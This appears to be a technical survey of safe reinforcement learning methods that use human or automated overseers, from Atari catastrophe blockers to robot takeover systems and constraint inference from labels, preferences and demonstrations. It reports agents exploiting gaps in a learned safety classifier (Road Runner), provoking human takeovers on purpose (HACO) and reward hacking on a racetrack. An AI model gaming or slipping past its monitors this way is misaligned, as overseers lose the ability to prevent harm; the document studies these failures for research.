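In Road Runner, an agent can gain points by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than on the harder second level. Agents without oversight are known to learn this trick.

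An early version of the classifier kept deaths very rare for most of the training, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. This position looks different from the others, which is presumably why the classifier missed the danger. The agent found this gap through random exploration, which required no knowledge of the classifier, and the extra points then reinforced the behaviour.

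The researchers looked through the 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the classifier. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. But they made these corrections only after the failure. Agents had already found different gaps in an even earlier version, and the method provides no way to tell how many are left.

The underlying problem is distribution shift. The classifier learned from situations the agent encountered early in training, then had to judge an agent that had trained for 16 million frames. Saunders and colleagues suggest further rounds of human labelling as the agent's behaviour changes.

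The Pong classifier was more robust. It blocked every catastrophe by agents with other designs, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. However, although that agent had learned to enter the zone, ordinary Pong doesn't reward doing so, so it had less incentive than the Road Runner agent to keep looking for a way in.

### Why penalties alone never brought catastrophes to zero

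The researchers also tested penalties without blocking. After the period of human oversight, these agents were free to cause catastrophes but received a large negative reward for each one. In Pong, the penalty exceeded the best achievable score by 46 points, so a catastrophe could never pay. Even so, the catastrophe rate did not appear to approach zero in any of the games. (In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm capped every reward and penalty at one point, so a catastrophe there could still be worthwhile.)

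To find the cause, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe while the classifier was there to block it. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it sampled its actions from the policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one. The table gives the number of attempted catastrophes per episode.

| Choice of action | Still learning | Learning switched off |
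|---|---|---|
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing random choice alone made the agent attempt catastrophic actions more often, so randomness cannot be the main cause of these attempts. Switching off learning alone reduced them by three quarters, and making both changes eliminated them. When the agent kept learning, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action continued to move between one in a billion and three in ten, long after it had mastered the game.

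Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets the penalty. Once it avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience no longer includes penalties. Further training on that experience changes the same network weights, until the agent tries the catastrophic action again and has to relearn how bad it is. An agent with a blocker also forgets, but it relearns from a blocked attempt instead of a real catastrophe. The blocker therefore has to stay on for as long as the agent learns. Freezing the policy would stop the forgetting, but it only helps if the catastrophic action is improbable when the policy is frozen.

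### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t · ρ · N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each one that shows an attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of such examples the classifier needs. For Pong, this is 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours.

This figure is low because an untrained agent often tries to move the paddle into the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous oversight.

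As an agent gets safer, it takes longer to collect the examples needed to improve its safety further. Even a careful agent still needs a blocker, because one attempt per 100,000 frames adds up to 1,000 attempts over 100 million frames. Faster learning can even make labelling take longer, since the agent stops producing examples sooner.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Space Invaders. After the overseer blocked its shots at the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to its left and didn't go under the other two for many episodes. The researchers estimated that it would take 70 hours to collect examples for all three barriers. They solved this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. This fix works only if someone knows where the dangers are and can put the agent next to them.

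In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would have to watch for two and a half years. People can't judge an observation in much less than 0.1 seconds, so any further reduction in human time has to come from lowering ρ and N. Saunders and colleagues propose agents that seek out danger early in training, and classifiers that learn from fewer examples. They also suggest calling the overseer only when the agent comes near a known danger or an unfamiliar situation. The software could block the unfamiliar action and let the person judge it later, much as SABRE does. But the software that decides when to call must not miss any new kind of catastrophe.

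### Looking several steps ahead

The 2017 classifier judged one action at a time, so it could prevent only catastrophes that the agent can avoid at the last moment. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, removed this restriction. Their method, MBHI, trains four classifiers on human labels and also learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. Before each action, it simulates the next few steps of the current policy and averages the danger scores for each step over the classifiers and several versions of the model. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, a planner searches for a safer sequence of actions and carries out the first one. (The planner's objective as printed adds the predicted danger to the reward, but it should subtract it.)

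The person only needs to label contact with an obstacle as unsafe, and the simulation is used to identify which earlier actions lead to contact. In one task, a puck has to reach a target without touching a barrier. It moves at up to 0.025 units per step and can slow down by 0.002 per step, so it needs about 0.15 units to stop from full speed. MBHI looks ahead ten steps, in which the puck travels 0.25 units at full speed, so the warning comes early enough for the puck to stop.

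Xu and colleagues compared MBHI with a version of the 2017 scheme that used the same classifiers and planner. The older scheme worked when the puck could stop at once, but not when it needed time to brake, nor in the three tasks with a robot arm or a four-legged walker. MBHI nearly eliminated catastrophes in both puck tasks and reduced them in the others. It also counteracted forgetting by storing unsafe experiences separately and drawing half of each training batch from them.

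MBHI did not reduce the number of labels. The puck and arm tasks each took about three hours to label, and the walker tasks about five. At 0.1 seconds per label, three hours yields about 108,000 labels, more than five times as many as in Pong. To keep dangerous examples frequent, the researchers hid the penalty from the agent during labelling and sometimes started it near the obstacle. Doing this with a real machine would mean deliberately steering it towards danger. Someone also has to choose how far ahead to look in each task, and the method has no theoretical guarantee.

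*SafeDojo* (2026) applies look-ahead to robots that use camera images to follow spoken or written instructions. The robot's policy trains inside a learned video model, where a small network predicts the probability of contact at each step. Mistakes during this training do no damage, but the policy's safety is limited by the accuracy of the video model and the contact predictor.

### Taking over the controls

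A driving instructor can do more than veto a single action. The instructor takes the wheel, steers the car out of danger and hands back control, and the student learns from the demonstration. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, gave this role to a trained driving policy in a simulator. Their method, EGPO, lets the expert take over whenever it gives the agent's proposed action a probability density below η. The expected number of unsafe steps during training, with later ones discounted by γ, is then at most

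ε/(1 − γ) · (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)),

where ε is the highest probability, in any state, that the expert acts unsafely, and K measures how wide a range of actions the expert accepts. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.5 and K = 1, the bound is about 10,000 · ε. To keep it below 0.01, the expert may make an unsafe move only about once in a million steps.

EGPO removes the human labour, but it needs an expert driver for the same task, and if one already exists there is much less reason to train another. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) contrasts this with its own approach, in which a guide trained only to stay safe can help agents with different goals.

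*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) replaced the expert policy with a person at a steering wheel and pedals. Training with its method, HACO, took 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 8,316 of those steps. Training involved about 30 collisions, compared with 1,840 for the safest reinforcement learning method without a human and more than 24,000 for the least safe. The trained agent reached its destination in 83 per cent of test drives, about as often as the best of those methods, while the human expert did so in 98 per cent.

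Much of this difference comes from the other methods' longer training, which lasted a million steps. Per thousand steps, HACO had 1.0 collisions and the safest of the others had 1.8. This comparison probably makes the others look safer than they were, since most of their steps came after the dangerous early phase. HACO avoids the labour problem mainly by making training so short that a person can stay until the end, so it needs no classifier to take over. But nothing protects the agent after training, and in the test drives it had 0.79 collisions per episode, compared with 0.16 for the human expert.

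As with a shield, the agent may come to rely on being corrected. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty for interventions, the agent learned to drive straight at the edge of the road so that the person would take over. Peng and colleagues guard against this by counting each step of takeover toward a limit, which they enforce with a Lagrange multiplier.

Li and colleagues instead penalise the action that triggers a takeover, in proportion to how much it differs from the person's correction. With a fixed penalty, the agent did not move at all in tests. People react late, so the penalty can fall on an action that was already correct, but a proportional penalty does little harm in that case. Drivers usually rescue a car by slowing it down, and the agent copied this habit, driving slowly and giving way too often.

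*HAIM-DRL* (2024) extends this approach and reduces the number of human interventions from 8,369 to 7,759, a saving of about 7 per cent.

### Automating the overseer of a real robot

Learning on real robots still relies on people to prevent damage. *ConRFT* (2025) calls human intervention essential when a robot hits obstacles or applies too much force. In *HELP* (2026), a remote operator watches video feeds from several robots and takes control of one at a time, while a second person on the floor can interrupt any of them with a portable keyboard. This requires less labour per robot, but makes it harder to notice every danger in time.

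*ROVE* (2026) treats human takeovers as data of mixed quality and learns to separate useful corrections from noise. A person who takes over a humanoid robot with dexterous hands needs a moment to adapt, so the first movements may be poor. The Road Runner researchers had to do similar work by hand when they corrected their labels.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, automate most of the takeovers with a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. It estimates progress V on a scale from 0 to 1 and computes a risk score

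R = (1 − V) · Σ γⁱ(ε − ΔVᵢ),

where ΔVᵢ is the gain in progress i steps ago, ε is the gain expected per step, and γ gives older steps less weight. When the score is high, a recovery policy steers the robot towards a promising state from past experience. On five tasks with a robot arm, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent, and the success rate rose from 81 to 88 per cent.

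This "risk" is that the robot gets stuck. If the robot gains ε at every step, the score is zero, even if it is pressing hard enough to break a part. Deng and colleagues chose this signal because they consider safe rollouts that make no progress to be the main source of human work. Their system therefore reduces the labour of training but does not replace the person who watches for damage.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of an overseer that stays fixed while the agent improves by having the overseer keep learning during training. The overseer chooses among letting the policy act, steering the robot back to a demonstrated path, and running a programmed routine. It periodically stops helping the policy for a while, because constant assistance would hide how capable the policy has become.

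People controlled the robot in 0.77 per cent of steps, compared with 54 per cent for HIL-SERL, an established method in which a person makes all the corrections. For wiping a whiteboard, HIL-SERL needed human control in 63.1 per cent of steps in these experiments but 30.5 per cent in the *UniIntervene* experiments, so these percentages depend on more than the method. Lin and colleagues also keep a human override for safety outside the learned system.

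*Body and Soul* (2026) uses a vision-language model to take over from a robot during deployment. Each takeover has a limited budget and ends early if the robot stops making progress, drops an object or moves unsafely. Similar limits would also suit training, because an automated overseer can make mistakes.

### Language and vision models as judges

A model that can already recognize dangerous scenes could, in principle, do without the 120 examples and the hours of watching. So far, few experiments have used such models to keep an agent safe while it trains. *CAMEL* (2025) has a language model write simple policies that limit which actions a simulated robot tries, to speed up learning. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), a language model restricts the actions of a simulated cyber-defence agent early in training and is then gradually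 phased out. The agent got off to a faster start, but its policy became so narrow and overconfident that it had trouble improving beyond the language model's level.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) applies the idea of calling the overseer only when necessary. At each step of a tool-use task, the agent either acts or asks, and the overseer either trusts it or checks. The agent and the overseer are two versions of a 30-billion-parameter language model, and both learn by trial and error. During training, a tenth of their choices are random, and some lead to large penalties. The agent therefore learns when to ask partly by making the mistakes that the 2017 scheme was meant to prevent.

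Vision models have had the most direct test as safety judges. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, to compare images from driving simulators with descriptions such as a car about to crash into a barrier. The agent earned extra reward when an image matched a safe description, and matches with dangerous descriptions could raise the Lagrange multiplier, but CLIP did not block any actions.

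With CLIP, the share of test episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent in the hardest driving setting, but rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent in the easiest. Part of the improvement in the hardest setting may come from passivity, because 28.6 per cent of episodes there had no cost but almost no reward, compared with 5.2 per cent without CLIP. On a separate racing task, none of the CLIP scores rose in the 40 steps before a collision, and their effect on the multiplier was negligible.

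In a follow-up, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) examined what the score measures by applying it to racing runs by policies that had never received it. The gap between the "safe" and "danger" scores narrowed about 20 steps before contact, as a warning would, but the change was large when obstacles were far away (1.37 standard deviations) and small or absent when they were near (0.34). The change also stayed nearly the same when the researchers negated the safe descriptions.

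Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measures how much the image resembles a car on a racetrack, the scene common to all the descriptions. A car drifting off course no longer fits that scene and is also more likely to crash. The signal also depended on the camera, appearing only in the driver's view in the racing task and only from above in another task. When they trained new driving policies with a constant in place of the model's confidence score, the rate of very costly episodes stayed about the same.

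## Inferring the constraint from episode labels, preferences or demonstrations

The overseer of the Atari agents labelled one action at a time. A person can also label a whole episode, say which of two episodes was safer, or demonstrate how to do the task properly. This usually takes less effort but leaves more for the learned oracle to infer. A label on an episode doesn't show which step was at fault. A preference shows which episode was safer but not whether either was safe enough, and a demonstration doesn't show why the demonstrator avoided a place.

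### Labels on whole segments

Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback, or RLSF, is for designers who know the reward and the budget but cannot write down the cost. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, learn the cost in rounds:

1. The agent runs its current policy.
2. An evaluator watches some of the runs, cut into segments of k steps, and marks a segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step.
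3. A classifier learns from all the labels so far which pairs of state and action are unsafe.
4. The algorithm gives those pairs a cost of 1 and all others a cost of 0, and updates the policy with PPO-Lagrangian.

Let p(s, a) be the classifier's probability that the pair (s, a) is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its probability of being safe is the product Π p(s, a) over its steps. The standard way to train such a classifier is to maximise the log-likelihood of the labels. Each safe segment contributes log Π p(s, a) to this sum, and each unsafe one contributes log(1 − Π p(s, a)).

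The second term fails on long segments. Suppose an untrained classifier gives every step a 90 per cent chance of being safe. Over 500 steps the product is about 10⁻²³, so the classifier already predicts that the segment is almost certainly unsafe. An unsafe label matches that prediction and doesn't help identify which step was at fault. When Chirra and colleagues tried this likelihood on whole trajectories, the gradient used to adjust the network quickly vanished or exploded.

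They therefore replace 1 − Π p with Π (1 − p), which amounts to treating every step of an unsafe segment as unsafe. Each step inherits the label of its segment, and the classifier learns from single steps. If a pair occurs g times in safe segments and b times in unsafe ones, the best estimate is

p = g / (g + b),

and the oracle treats the pair as unsafe if p is below one half. A safe state that appears in 30 safe and 50 unsafe segments scores 30/80 = 0.375, so the oracle marks it as unsafe.

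If the labels are correct, a single segment labeled safe proves that everything in it is safe, so RLSF disregards proof from 30 segments in this example. But it tolerates some labeling mistakes. If the evaluator overlooks a hazard in 40 of 100 segments, the hazard scores 0.4 and still counts as unsafe, whereas a rule that accepted every safe label as correct would classify it as safe after the first mistake.

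The averaging most distorts the scores of states that every run passes through. If the evaluator labels whole runs and 70 per cent of them are unsafe, the starting state scores 0.3. Every policy then incurs a cost at its first step, and with a budget of zero, no policy is feasible until enough safe runs have accumulated. Chirra and colleagues used one-step segments in driving simulations because untrained policies were so unsafe that the evaluator would have had to reject every long segment.

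They also prove that the replacement loss is never lower than the original loss, so a classifier with a low replacement loss also fits the labels well. This guarantee helps little with long segments, because even a perfectly correct classifier has an infinite replacement loss if an unsafe segment contains a single safe step.

### Can the inferred cost be too low?

Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy that keeps the inferred cost within the budget is truly safe, because its true cost is within the budget too. A truly unsafe pair never occurs in a safe segment, so its g and its score are both 0. All errors are therefore false positives, and the inferred cost is never below the true cost.

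The argument holds for a table of counts with correct labels and at least one entry for every pair. If the evaluator overlooks a hazard in 60 of 100 segments, the hazard scores 0.6 and is classified as safe. For a pair that never occurred, g + b is 0 and the formula gives no estimate. A neural network always gives an estimate, but for an unseen pair it can only extrapolate from similar ones. It may also score a small hazard as safe because the area around it is safe. Chirra and colleagues used neural networks in their experiments, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the policies they trained.

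One task, with a budget of zero, required a robot to circle without crossing two boundaries. RLSF's policies violated the constraint in 1.9 per cent of steps, compared with 0.4 per cent for the best run of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. The evaluator was a script that made no mistakes. Since PPO-Lagrangian committed some violations even with the true cost, the classifier probably accounts for only part of the 1.9 per cent.

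False positives can also become permanent. If the oracle wrongly marks a region as unsafe, the policy avoids it and never collects the labels that would correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues saw policies become too cautious when the classifier learned only from recent labels, and they suspect this feedback loop is the cause. Adding a constant to the budget to compensate raised the reward on a car-circling task, but the guarantee then holds only if the constant is no larger than the overestimate, which is unknown.

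### How many labels RLSF needs

To save labels, the method sends the evaluator only runs with at least e unfamiliar states. It converts each state into a short binary code, which similar states usually share, and counts how often each code has occurred in labelled runs. A state is unfamiliar if its code has a count of zero. (The printed algorithm tests for a count above zero, which would select the familiar runs.) As the policy stabilizes, the number of runs sent for labelling falls automatically.

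In one comparison, this rule used about 1,950 questions and did better than methods that picked runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty with a budget of 2,000. Chirra and colleagues expect feedback to correct false negatives, because the policy visits the regions where they occur. But once a region's codes are familiar, visiting it no longer triggers a question, so false negatives there may persist.

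For seven tasks with simple limits on position or speed, one label per run of 500 or 1,000 steps was enough, and the evaluator judged about 650 to 4,200 runs per task. In the harder navigation tasks, the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, and longer segments led to much more overestimation, so the evaluator had to label single steps. One of these tasks took 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps, or 7.9 million labels. At a tenth of a second per label, a person would need more than nine days without a break.

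RLSF earned at least roughly 80 per cent of the reward of PPO-Lagrangian's best run on 7 of 11 tasks. SIM, the method that imitates good runs, did worse, although it received a label for every run. On the half-cheetah it earned 257, compared with 2,113 for RLSF and 2,787 for PPO-Lagrangian. SIM's results here are much less encouraging than those Hoang and colleagues reported on the two tasks where they tested it with labels alone.

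### Assigning blame step by step

RLSF assumes that each state-action pair is safe or unsafe on its own. Many rules instead limit a total, such as the time a car spends outside its lane. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) learns from an evaluator who accepts a run as long as an unknown cumulative cost stays under an unknown limit, neither of which the designer has to specify. Its main assumption is that once a run becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable.

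TraCeS processes a run step by step, keeps a summary of what has happened so far, and predicts the probability that the run is still acceptable. Each step multiplies this probability by a factor between 0 and 1. If the prediction falls from 0.98 to 0.49 at step 40, the factor is 0.5, and the step receives a cost of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. A step that leaves the prediction unchanged has a cost of zero.

Unlike RLSF, TraCeS fits the product of these factors directly to the evaluator's labels. It adds logarithms instead of multiplying small numbers, and caps the cost of a single step at 7. The evaluator can also label a run at checkpoints. If a run is acceptable at step 20 and unacceptable at step 40, the violation happened in between.

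This makes TraCeS less likely to attribute rejections to the starting state. Doing so would also lower the predictions for accepted runs, which begin in the same state. The fit therefore improves when TraCeS attributes rejections to steps that occur mainly in rejected runs. Low and colleagues caution that the result is still only a useful substitute for the true cost, because different ways of dividing responsibility among the steps can explain the same labels.

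The designer chooses d, the share of runs that should be acceptable, and the policy must keep its average total cost at or below −ln d, which is 0.105 for d = 0.9. By Jensen's inequality, the average predicted probability of acceptance is then at least 0.9. However, a policy can reach that average and still exceed the cost limit. If nine runs in ten are certain to be acceptable and the tenth has a probability of 0.01, the average probability is 0.901, but the average cost is 0.46, so the algorithm rejects the policy. TraCeS is therefore stricter than the designer asked, provided its predictions are right.

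On eight simulated tasks with a true cost limit of 25, TraCeS had average costs between 11 and 24. RLSF, which was given the limit, stayed below it on seven tasks but averaged 33.8 on one of the car-circling tasks, despite its supposed bias towards caution. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight tasks and needed fewer labelled runs on six. But on the two-legged walker, RLSF earned more reward (2,798 compared with 2,211) at a lower cost (0.3 compared with 24.1).

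Low and colleagues also ran a small test in which a human labelled whether a simulated runner fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled episodes per training run, TraCeS avoided violations more often than RLSF.

### Comparing two runs

Someone who finds it hard to say whether a ride was acceptable may still know which of two rides was safer. The usual model of such choices, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each run τ a learned cost C(τ). It sets the probability that the person prefers run 1 to run 2 at

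σ(C(τ₂) − C(τ₁)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If the cost of run 2 is 2 higher than that of run 1, the person prefers run 1 with probability 88 per cent. Adding 100 to the cost of every run changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons alone cannot determine the limit.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* therefore adds a label of safe or unsafe for each run. The method, PbCRL, treats this label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose cost it sets to 0. A run τ with learned cost C(τ) then has probability σ(−C(τ)) of being safe. This builds the threshold into the cost function, so the policy only has to keep its average learned cost at or below 0.

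The average cost is difficult to learn from rankings and labels because they contain little information about the size of each cost. Suppose nine of a policy's ten runs are 5 units below the budget and the tenth exceeds it by 60. The average is 1.5 above the budget, so the policy is not feasible. A model that gives the nine safe runs a cost of −2 and the unsafe one a cost of +2 classifies every run correctly, but its average is −1.6, so the policy is wrongly judged feasible. Lopsided distributions like this are common, since a robot that has hit one obstacle often hits more.

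PbCRL's remedy is a "dead zone" of width δ. Training aims for costs above δ for unsafe runs, instead of just above 0, which stretches the unsafe side of the distribution. The paper proves that the stretched distribution has a heavier tail than the original, but not that it matches the true one. During policy training, the algorithm adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe runs equals the labelled share. In the example, both shares are one in ten from the start, so this adjustment would not detect the error. The average would rise above 0 only if the unsafe run's learned cost were more than 18.

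The method nevertheless did well in simulation. The table compares it with three others on two navigation tasks. The costs are the true ones, averaged over runs.

| Source of the cost | Goal: reward | Goal: cost (budget 20) | Button: reward | Button: cost (budget 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 23.5 | 20.7 | 9.0 | 38.3 |
| PbCRL | 23.4 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 37.5 |
| Standard preference model | 24.3 | 27.0 | 9.0 | 50.8 |
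| RLSF | 5.8 | 8.2 | −2.0 | 4.3 |

The standard preference model was too permissive, and RLSF was far too cautious. The paper attributes this caution to RLSF learning from segments. In Chirra and colleagues' own experiments, with single-step labels and a budget of 40, RLSF earned 24.7 on a similar goal task.

An initial δ of 1 worked best. With δ = 0 the policies broke the limit, and with δ = 2 they became too cautious. The researchers could see this because they had the true costs, which a designer with an unwritten constraint does not have. PbCRL also includes a term that rewards the cost model for giving different runs clearly different costs, which gives the policy a stronger signal to learn from. Without this term, the final reward on the Goal task fell from 23.4 to 20.7.

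Most of the comparisons can come from stored runs, before policy training starts. Some fresh labels are still needed, because a cost model trained only on stored runs led to a cost of 22.7 on the Goal task. The method assumes that people never contradict themselves or make mistakes.

### Explaining what a demonstrator avoids

Demonstrations contain no violations, so the learner has to infer the constraint from the reward the expert gives up. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter way to the goal, but a lion lives on it. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge despite the lower reward, so the learner can conclude that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

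Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It assumes the learner knows the reward and how the environment works, and that demonstrators choose among the permitted runs with probabilities proportional to exp(β · reward). A larger β means they choose the highest-reward run more reliably.

Suppose the lower bridge earns 10, the upper bridge 8 and a detour through a swamp 2, with β = 1. If everything were permitted, a demonstrator would have a 12 per cent chance of taking the upper bridge, and the chance that five demonstrators all took it would be about 1 in 42,000. If the lower bridge is forbidden, the chance that all five take the upper bridge rises to 98.8 per cent. Forbidding the swamp as well raises it to 100 per cent.

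Likelihood alone would favour banning everything the demonstrators didn't do, because forbidding something that nobody demonstrated never makes the demonstrations less likely. Scobee and Sastry therefore look for the smallest set of bans that explains the data well. Their algorithm starts with no bans and repeatedly bans the state-action pair whose removal raises the likelihood most.

Demonstrations also provide little evidence about places the demonstrators had no reason to visit. The five runs are strong evidence against the lower bridge but almost none about the swamp, which may be harmless or full of crocodiles. If the algorithm leaves the swamp open and a later task rewards crossing it, the agent will go in. The opposite mistake, banning something safe, happens when the learner has the wrong reward. If the lower bridge has no lion but shakes so badly that it is worth only 5 to the demonstrators,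 they will mostly avoid it, and a learner that believes it is worth 10 will infer a ban.

Later work relaxed the original method's assumptions. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended it to stochastic environments and also inferred how much risk the demonstrator accepts. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) approximates a continuous system with a finite table. When tested on a pendulum, the inferred constraints transferred well to the original system.

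Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of bans with a neural network that scores each state-action pair between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between improving the policy's reward under the current scores and updating the network. Each update raises the scores along the expert's runs and lowers them along the policy's. These changes cancel where the policy behaves like the expert. An extra term pulls all scores towards 1, which again favours few bans.

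The method was tested on two simulated robots that can run backwards more easily than forwards. It inferred from expert demonstrations that the robots must not move back past a certain line, and it reached expert-level reward. It also stopped an agent on a racetrack from cheating by stepping back and forth on one golden tile instead of driving laps. The theory covers only deterministic environments and constraints that must never be violated, so it does not apply to constraints that limit only the average number of violations.

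### SafeQIL: staying near the demonstrations

An agent can also use demonstrations without reconstructing the constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, which trains a classifier φ to estimate whether a state looks like one from the demonstrations. The agent's estimate of future reward counts mainly the task reward in familiar states and mainly a penalty of ln φ in unfamiliar ones. This penalty is −0.7 at φ = 0.5 and −4.6 at φ = 0.01. Training also lowers the estimate for an unfamiliar state if it exceeds the estimate for the most similar demonstrated state. (The printed formula selects the least similar one.) The agent therefore has a reason to return to familiar states after leaving them.

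Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four tasks. The table gives average reward and, after the slash, average cost. VICRL is a variant of inverse constrained reinforcement learning that estimates a probability distribution over constraints. The last column is for an agent that ignores safety.

| Task | Human | SafeQIL | VICRL | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
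| Goal | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 27.5 / 49.2 |
| Circle | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 58.8 / 392.2 |
| Button | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 19.5 / 299.3 |
| Push | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 1.5 / 245.4 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task by 30 to 93 per cent compared with the agent that ignored safety. It also had lower costs than Anwar and colleagues' method in both settings the researchers tried. But SafeQIL still violated the constraint often, whereas the human never did. It also earned less reward than the human on three of the four tasks, so it was too cautious in some places and too permissive in others. The cap on unfamiliar states mainly made results more consistent. Without it, the average cost on the Goal task was slightly lower, at 29.0, but varied about five times as much between training runs.

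### Which inferred constraints transfer

An agent can repeat a demonstrated task even if it has inferred the wrong explanation for the demonstrations, but it needs the right one when the reward, the robot or the environment changes.

A penalty learned from one task often fails on the next. As with the Lagrange multiplier, only a penalty of exactly 4 explains the two-route robot's mixture of fast and slow runs, but under that penalty, always driving fast scores just as well as the mixture, even though it breaks the budget. If the fast route later earns 12 instead of 10, the same mixture requires a penalty of 6, so no single penalty explains the mixture in both tasks. A budget of 0.25 crossings is correct for both rewards. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that both problems with penalties can arise in constrained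 decision problems generally.

A learner that tries to recover the reward but ignores the constraint may instead recover the reward minus the penalty, according to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In the robot example, this would make the fast route worth 6, the same as the slow one. A robot with this reward would have no reason to switch to the fast route if the operator lifted the constraint. The paper also proves that, if the reward can be any function, only the expert's own reward, up to an added constant, carries over to slightly different dynamics and all possible budgets.

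CoCoRL, a method by Lindner and colleagues, uses no penalties. It learns from demonstrators who share a constraint but have different, unknown goals, such as drivers who turn left or right at the same junction. It describes each policy by its average totals of certain features and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of those features. If two policies stay within every budget, any mixture of them does too. The method therefore permits exactly the policies whose features match some mixture of the demonstrations.

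Suppose the features are the minutes per run that a robot spends on a pavement and in a car park. One demonstrator spends 10 minutes on the pavement and 0 in the car park, another spends 0 and 8, and a third avoids both areas. A policy that spends 5 and 3 is a mixture of these three, so it is safe. A policy that spends 6 and 6 is not, so the method rejects it. Without the third demonstrator, the method would also reject 5 and 3, because it has no rule that less time is safer. For another feature, such as speed on a motorway, too low a value could be the violation.

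Every policy in this set is safe even if the demonstrators performed the task poorly, as long as they were safe and the features include everything the costs depend on. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe from the same demonstrations. The safety guarantee holds for any new reward. It also holds for new dynamics if the costs depend on the features in the same way and the budgets stay the same, although the new environment may have no policy in the set. When the averages are estimated from recorded runs, a policy in the set may exceed a budget somewhat, and halving the possible excess takes four times as many runs.

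CoCoRL remains conservative unless it has many varied demonstrators. The best policies for different goals lie at corners of the true safe set, and the demonstrations have to cover the corners that matter. For a 95 per cent chance of losing no reward, the bound is about 1,060 optimal demonstrators with 10 corners and about 15,200 with 100 corners. If the demonstrators only tend towards better policies, the bound can reach billions even with two features.

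Experiments on transfer have been more encouraging than the theory, at least when the new agent faces the same dangers. Anwar and colleagues applied a constraint learned from a four-legged robot to a point-shaped robot with a different reward, and to the same four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both reached expert-level reward. Two simpler methods also prevented violations, but their agents earned less reward than one that ignored the constraint, so these methods had evidently banned too much. One of them had matched Anwar and colleagues' method on the original task, where the excess bans did no visible harm.

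Chirra and colleagues transferred a cost in the other direction, from a point-shaped robot to a dog-like one. On the circling task, the new robot earned a reward of 2.0, compared with 2.7 with the true cost, and violated the constraint slightly less often. In both studies, the researchers had to leave the first robot's joint or motion readings out of the classifier's input so that a different robot could use the classifier. Someone therefore has to know which inputs are relevant to safety, even if nobody can write down the rule.

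*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) presents a method for splitting demonstrated behaviour into a reward for the task and a remaining penalty, so that the penalty can guide a robot with new objects that move differently.

### Matching the evidence to the task

The choice of data depends largely on whether the agent may violate the constraint while it learns. Labels and preferences show where the boundary is only if some runs cross it, so they suit simulators. Demonstrations need no violations, so they are the natural choice for a real machine, and CoCoRL is the safest way to use them if its features are complete. This approach needs demonstrators with different goals, because a single expert who does one task well reveals little about states that only other tasks lead to.

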